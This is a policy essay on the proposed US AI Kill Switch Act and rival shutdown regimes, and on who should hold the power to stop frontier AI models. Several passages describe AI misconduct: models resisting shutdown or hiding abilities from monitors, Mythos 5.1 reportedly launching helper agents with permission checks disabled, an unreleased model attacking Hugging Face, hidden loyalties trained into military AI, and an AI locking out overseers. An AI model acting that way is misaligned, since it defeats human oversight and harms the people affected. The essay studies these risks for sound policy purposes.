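The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, covers a company that meets two main tests. The company must offer others access to an AI system whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and it must have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

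Read literally, the revenue test leaves a large gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If each new model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest, and by then Anthropic had already released successors. CISA could close this gap by treating a family of models as one system. The bill also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody else has access to it.

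Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down completely.

When CISA writes the detailed rules, it must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, which has a similar title, proposed many of the same steps. CISA must also weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

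### When the government could give the order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
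- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires harm. The last is very broad because it includes a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission. Anthropic has reported that Mythos 5.1 very rarely launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. An official could plausibly call that a covered incident, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

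The list is also oddly narrow for the threats the bill is meant to address. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But when a person tricks a model into finding software flaws, the model is not resisting shutdown, hiding from a monitor or pursuing a goal of its own, so Amazon's finding probably would not have allowed the Secretary to act. An attacker who used a jailbreak to cause $100 million in damage might trigger the second condition, but only after the damage.

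The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack either, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer being red-teamed. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing an order would rely on that phrase.

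A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is slow given that the June order took effect within hours. Once the Secretary had issued an order, the company would have to act as soon as possible to preserve the model's weights and records and, where practicable, to warn users. CISA would check that the company had complied, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

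The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger penalty would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be about 15%.

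### Would a mandatory switch be a weakness?

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the bill would require companies to build a backdoor into their own products. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw in that access mechanism. The article acknowledges that the chip put private messages at risk, whereas a hijacked kill switch could take down systems that banks, power grids and water companies rely on. It adds that foreign governments may avoid American AI agents if they know somebody in the United States can turn the agents off.

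Lieu does not answer this point directly in the August article, but compares the bill to the emergency stops on factory machines and subways, the remote erase function on a stolen iPhone, and government recalls of food, toys and cars. Lieu also stresses that officials should restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The bill's wording is looser, requiring an action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues that reliable brakes would help American companies win customers in higher-stakes markets.

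For hosted models, the backdoor comparison seems overstated. Anthropic switched off two models in an evening although no law required it to have a switch, so the bill would mostly preserve an ability that such companies already have. The company would also operate the switch itself, on the government's order, whereas the 1993 chip was designed to give officials access.

The objection would be stronger if CISA's rules required companies to reach copies running on customers' own machines. Attackers would want to steal a remote command that can stop a model inside a power company's control room. The bill calls for voluntary standards on shutting systems down but sets no security requirements for the switch itself, such as approval by several people. The June order has already shown foreign customers that the US government can cut them off even without the bill.

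At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House, on 18 November. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with transparency, audits and incident reports, and as introduced it would bar states from adding obligations in those areas. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would keep state laws that give people more protection. Lieu says any federal standard should be a minimum that states can exceed.

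### State, European and Chinese powers

In 2024, two years before the federal bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed in 2025. The EU's AI Act and China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) both let officials stop a service, but for very different reasons.

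| Power | Who decides | Threshold | How quickly | Who reviews | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | National security risk from foreign access | Immediately | Courts, on limited grounds | Available, but legally doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No fixed deadline for stopping | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | In committee |
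| California SB 1047 | The developer; a court if the attorney general sued | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | "Promptly" | State courts | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | The developer | None for a shutdown | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State courts, for fines | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | None for a shutdown | Incident reports within 72 hours | State courts, for fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
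| EU AI Act | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed deadline | EU courts | In force since August 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Serious breach of the rules, or refusal to correct one | No fixed deadline | A higher authority or the courts | In force |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. This would not have covered copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not have recalled. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would carry out a shutdown. Companies renting out large computing clusters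 would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

Under SB 1047, no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have sued, and a judge could then have issued an injunction. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the public might wrongly feel safe. The federal bill also selects models using a $100 million training cost, so the same criticism applies.

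SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not include a shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Officials can learn of problems through both laws, but neither gives them the power to shut a model down.

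The European Commission has the clearest legal power over a general-purpose model of any authority in the table. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations for new general-purpose models began to apply.

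The EU process leaves room for negotiation. The Commission can evaluate a model, ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of removing the model. This process suits a dispute about a filter better than an agent that is attacking someone's servers. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a company could comply by withdrawing a model from Europe while still selling it elsewhere. Companies can check location much more easily than nationality.

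China's rules mainly govern what a service produces. Under the *Interim Measures*, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the model and report to regulators. It must also restrict or cut off users who break the law. Regulators can order a provider to correct a breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. They can also have technical measures taken against a foreign service that breaks the rules. A provider can go to court or ask a higher authority to reconsider an order, which normally stays in force in the meantime. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company only tests internally. The American bill wouldn't cover such a model either.

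### Voluntary promises and the White House accord

The US government has also tried to avoid needing shutdown orders. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers can give officials access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. When Kessler was asked in July whether the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June letter may therefore influence developers even if a court would have struck it down.

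On 29 September, Trump and several companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and that adopting it did not change the legal definition. Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord gives no official a new legal power to stop a model. It also sets no threshold for a shutdown and creates no court to review one. Each company still decides whether to stop its own models, unless the government uses a law to intervene.

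Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are agreed.

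## Who should hold the power to control and stop frontier models

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. Voters may press lawmakers for answers. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development.

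The three answers depend on one another. An official who can only suspend one account will do little damage by mistake, so weak evidence may be enough. Someone who can switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on needs much stronger evidence. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to work out where an incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The developer may not control that measure. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the developer can block the account, but stopping an escaped agent may take several companies, so a law that names the official who gives the order answers only part of the first question.

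### Nobody in control, or one person in control

A powerful AI system that obeys one person or faction is also a danger, though debates about shutdown usually focus on the opposite case, a harmful system that nobody can stop. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could let someone seize a government without human helpers. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse.

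Davidson and colleagues think this could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI project could train a hidden loyalty into a military system, which would pass its security tests and act on that loyalty after deployment. A few insiders could keep for themselves the only models with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use them to gain power until nobody could resist. Davidson and colleagues can't draw on past cases because they are making a forecast about systems more capable than people. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly warns that a fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers may object to.

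Reducing the danger that nobody can stop a model can increase the danger that one party monopolizes AI, and vice versa. An official who could stop any model could switch off everyone else's and keep one running. Giving everybody the weights prevents a monopoly but makes the model impossible to withdraw. Corrigibility raises the same difficulty, because a model that accepts correction from whoever controls it will also accept it from someone who seized control illegitimately.

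The two dangers can also occur together. People who used AI to seize power would have to give it weapons and get rid of anyone who might restrain it. If the AI then turned out to have harmful aims of its own, nobody would be able to stop it.

### The company that built the model

The developer knows the model best and can usually stop it fastest. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that no kill switch will work unless companies have decided in advance how to respond when something goes wrong.

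Some developers also argue that voluntary restraint can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. When Karpf wrote this in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position.

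Suppose a company suspects that its model might cause $100 billion of damage, and that investigating would mean stopping the model for ten days at a cost of $50 million a day. Leaving aside customers' losses, stopping is worth the $500 million if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, stopping is in its financial interest only if the chance is above 5%. If the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, an honest executive who looks after shareholders will keep the model running. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would narrow this gap, though no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

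Developers can also give outsiders a role. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, and it has begun working with outside evaluators who have access like an employee's. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator can notice a danger that managers would prefer to ignore, but the managers still decide whether to stop the model unless the evaluator also has that power.

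Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned people not to trust big tech companies to regulate themselves.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers have the most freedom with models they never release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. People at both companies are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps letting outsiders benefit only through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

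Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't stop the model from misbehaving inside the company, as the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

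An internal-only model also gives a few people the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Executives could use hacking or planning skills that no rival, government or independent researcher could match or even examine. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover such a model. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several parties, which could mean giving access to government testers and outside evaluators but not to the public.

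The employees' account is worrying but hard to check. Mills's sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of their colleagues agree. Several employees said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, which is a reason not to leave the decision about internal models to executives alone.

### Officials who answer to a president

Government officials can see intelligence reports that companies can't, and they can act against every developer in the country. They also answer to voters through the president. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The export-control order of June 2026 showed how fast an executive order to a company can take effect.

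That order also showed how an administration might use such a power against a company it disliked. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as further proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. A different department issued the order and gave security reasons, so these facts don't prove that it was political. But without a published standard, neither the company nor the public could tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

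Supporters of executive power can reply that the remedy is a better law. Lieu's bill would set conditions for an order and allow an appeal. Rozenshtein starts from the opposite side but reaches a similar conclusion, that Congress must give officials meaningful standards and a defined process if they are going to switch frontier models on and off.

Even a well-written national law has limited reach. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. As the headline suggests, a British switch would do little about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

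### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials may want to stop a model, but they may also want to loosen its limits. The longest legal fight over a frontier model in 2026 was about limits that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

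On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. MeriTalk reports that the label also prevents contractors from using the company's models on defence contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it views as adversaries. The lawyer said the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs.

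The Pentagon had a serious argument about who should set the limits. Congress and the voters can hold officials to account for how the military behaves, but neither chose Anthropic's managers. A supplier that can forbid lawful operations has a kind of veto over defence policy.

Anthropic could answer that the law was not written with AI in mind. Government agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and Amodei argues that AI could use such data to infer the most private details of every citizen's life. "Any lawful use" might therefore include much of what people would call mass surveillance. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole, which would put the limit in a statute instead of a contract. Until Congress acts, the company's terms may be one of the few limits on this kind of surveillance.

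Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had issued two labels under different statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one of the labels in March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her finding that the Pentagon was punishing the company for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

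The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the other label. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one, Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the statute covers.

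The September ruling kept Claude out of the department's systems, despite Lin's decision on the other label. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options.

In February the Pentagon thought Anthropic's limits were too strict, and in June the White House thought its safeguards were too weak. Both complaints may have been sincere, because the first was about the military's own use and the second was about hackers. But an administration with both powers could tell a developer to lift a limit for the government or lose its other customers. A law that controls only who may stop a model would not remove that pressure. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer can build a hidden loyalty into all of them. Excluding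 a supplier for keeping its limits reduces that protection and may discourage the remaining suppliers from setting limits of their own.

### An agency with a narrow remit

On 10 June, two days before the government's order, Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous models. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

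Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four risks and to add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The outside assessment provides some of that protection, because officials who disliked a company would need someone else's evidence before they could act against it.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. A computing threshold spares small developers, but a new company that reached the frontier would have to pay for testing that Anthropic and OpenAI could spread over far larger revenues. The accusation is a reason for somebody other than the leading companies to write the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

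A regulator may also test for the wrong things. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules. He writes that when a company sets its list of safety requirements in advance, 95% of its effort may go to requirements that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Congress may take years to rewrite rules that a company can change in weeks.

The comparison with the FAA doesn't settle how independent the agency would be. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, and the president chooses its head. A new agency set up the same way would know more about AI than the White House, but it might not be free to disagree with it. Amodei's essay doesn't specify what protections he wants. They could include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published reasons for each decision, and a duty to treat models with similar test results alike.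 The last would have been useful in June, when eight other models could write the exploit that caused the trouble over Fable 5.

In November, Amodei expanded his outline for legislation to include evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and a way for governments to influence the pace of the whole field. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that if Congress does nothing, the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people.

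### Judges

Amodei suggests that a court or legal review panel could have its own "off switch" for one use of AI, fully autonomous weapons, so that a government could not use them unlawfully. Judges don't sell AI, federal judges don't run for re-election, and judges have to explain their decisions. Of all the candidates for this power, they have the least to gain from keeping a dangerous model running or shutting down a harmless one.

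But courts are slow. Five months passed between Judge Lin's first ruling on the Pentagon's label and her decision that the label was unlawful. Courts may also defer to the government when a check is most needed, as the D.C. Circuit did in April because of the military conflict.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied what would happen if US authorities tried to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If companies refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even with a court order, they might not know where the system was running, and backup generators could keep it going. In two recent events, data centres kept running after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for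 concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

Court review causes less delay if it happens after an emergency order takes effect. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Judges would still need technical advisers who worked for neither the government nor the developer.

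### An international body

A harmful AI agent can attack computers in any country, and a developer can move its work abroad. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The atomic agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it can't switch off a reactor. If a country breaks the rules, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are both permanent members.

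Amodei instead proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to rivals, and agree on compatible safety rules. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could coordinate a shutdown but not order one. It would also leave out China at first, and withdrawing an American model would still leave a Chinese one with similar skills available. In September he also called for coordination with China on safety, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

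A hotline is much more limited than a shared switch, but it could be more useful in the first hours of an emergency. Vermeer thinks that stopping a system globally would be almost impossible, but that local action would have been enough for the incidents so far. To act locally in several countries, governments mainly need to warn each other quickly and know whom to call.

### Copies for everyone

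Some people think nobody should have this power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open-weight models would prevent a few companies from concentrating power. If many people have the same model, no official can shut it down and no executive can reserve its capabilities for a private scheme.

Publishing a model's weights protects well against a monopoly but badly against misuse, because nobody can recall the copies. It works best in fields where defenders gain as much from a model as attackers do. Software may be such a field, since a model that finds a flaw can also help to fix it. Biology probably isn't, because Amodei expects attackers there to have a strong advantage, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

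Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because a government with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of the same model than a student with one chip.

A developer can share a model's abilities without giving away the weights. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. If the developer hosted the model, it could still stop the model if something went wrong. But people would depend on the developer for access, so the law would have to prevent the developer or the government from withdrawing it unfairly.

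### No new switch, or a general pause

Not everyone thinks governments need new shutdown powers. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, says AI systems can't yet take over computers in a way that stops people from shutting them down. Giella reports that Gates would rather have lawmakers require monitoring. So far, monitoring has been less reliable than the ability to shut systems down, since OpenAI missed warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. However, monitoring only helps if somebody acts on the alarms, and Gates's argument doesn't cover what should happen when a company ignores one.

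Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They think the AI Kill Switch Act is bad policy inspired by science fiction, and that the switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. They imagine an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, which would make a switch that relied on those passwords useless. The switch may therefore need to be somewhere the model can't reach, such as the building's power supply, though an attacker might still hijack it.

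The opponents have been winning in Congress. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. President Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, and before the midterm elections he promised to veto Democratic bills if Republicans lost their majority. They lost it, and the Democrats who take over in January have promised to act on AI.

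Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to intervene much earlier. They have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. A pause would reduce the need to decide whether each model is dangerous enough to stop, and if it applied to every developer, officials would have less room to single one out. But it would also stop useful work, and an American law can't bind developers in other countries.

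Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow down instead, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Critics can fairly answer that a leading company has more to lose from a pause than from slowing down. Under either proposal, somebody would still have to decide what to do about the models that already exist.

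### How many people should have to agree

No candidate does well on every test:

| Who decides | Technical knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Accountability | How the power could be abused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Minutes to hours | Large: a stop costs money and helps rivals | Mainly to its owners | Keeping a dangerous model running, or the best one for insiders |
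| Executive branch | Depends on its testers and the companies | Hours | Political, and it is also a customer | Elections and Congress | Punishing one company or favouring another |
| Independent agency | Good if it can hire experts | Months for approvals, hours with emergency powers | Moderate: staff may move to or from the industry | Its statute, Congress and the courts | Protecting established companies |
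| Courts | Low without advisers | Days to months | Small | Published reasons and appeals | Deferring to the government in a crisis |
| International body | Depends on what members share | Slow | Rivalry between countries | Weak | Vetoes that protect a member's own developers |
| Everyone | Varies | No recall possible | None in one place | None | Misuse by anyone with enough chips |

These weaknesses are a reason to divide the power. Suppose a company's safety chief, a regulator and a judge can each vote to stop a model. Each has a 20% chance of failing to vote for a stop in an emergency, and a 5% chance of voting for one when the model is harmless.

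| Votes needed | Real emergencies missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If one vote is enough, somebody will nearly always stop a dangerous model, but mistakes and abuse are common. If all three must agree, abuse is very rare, but the group misses almost half of the emergencies. These figures apply only if the three decide independently. If a president can dismiss the regulator and the company needs the president's goodwill, the second and third votes may add little, just as a second safety filter adds little when it misses the same requests as the first.

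The number of votes needed to stop a model can also depend on how long the stop lasts. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. In the earlier example, a one-day stop costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is at least 0.05% and a day is long enough to find out what is wrong. A thirty-day stop is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is at least 1.5%. One person could therefore be allowed to stop a model for a day, while a longer stop would need a second vote and better evidence.

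Removing a guardrail calls for the opposite rule. A mistaken stop usually does limited damage if it ends quickly, but someone who removes the limits on a powerful model may gain the means to prevent anyone from restoring them. That is an argument for requiring all three votes to lift a limit on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would object that it can't wait for a company and a judge during a war. Congress could answer by deciding in peacetime which limits the military may lift on its own.
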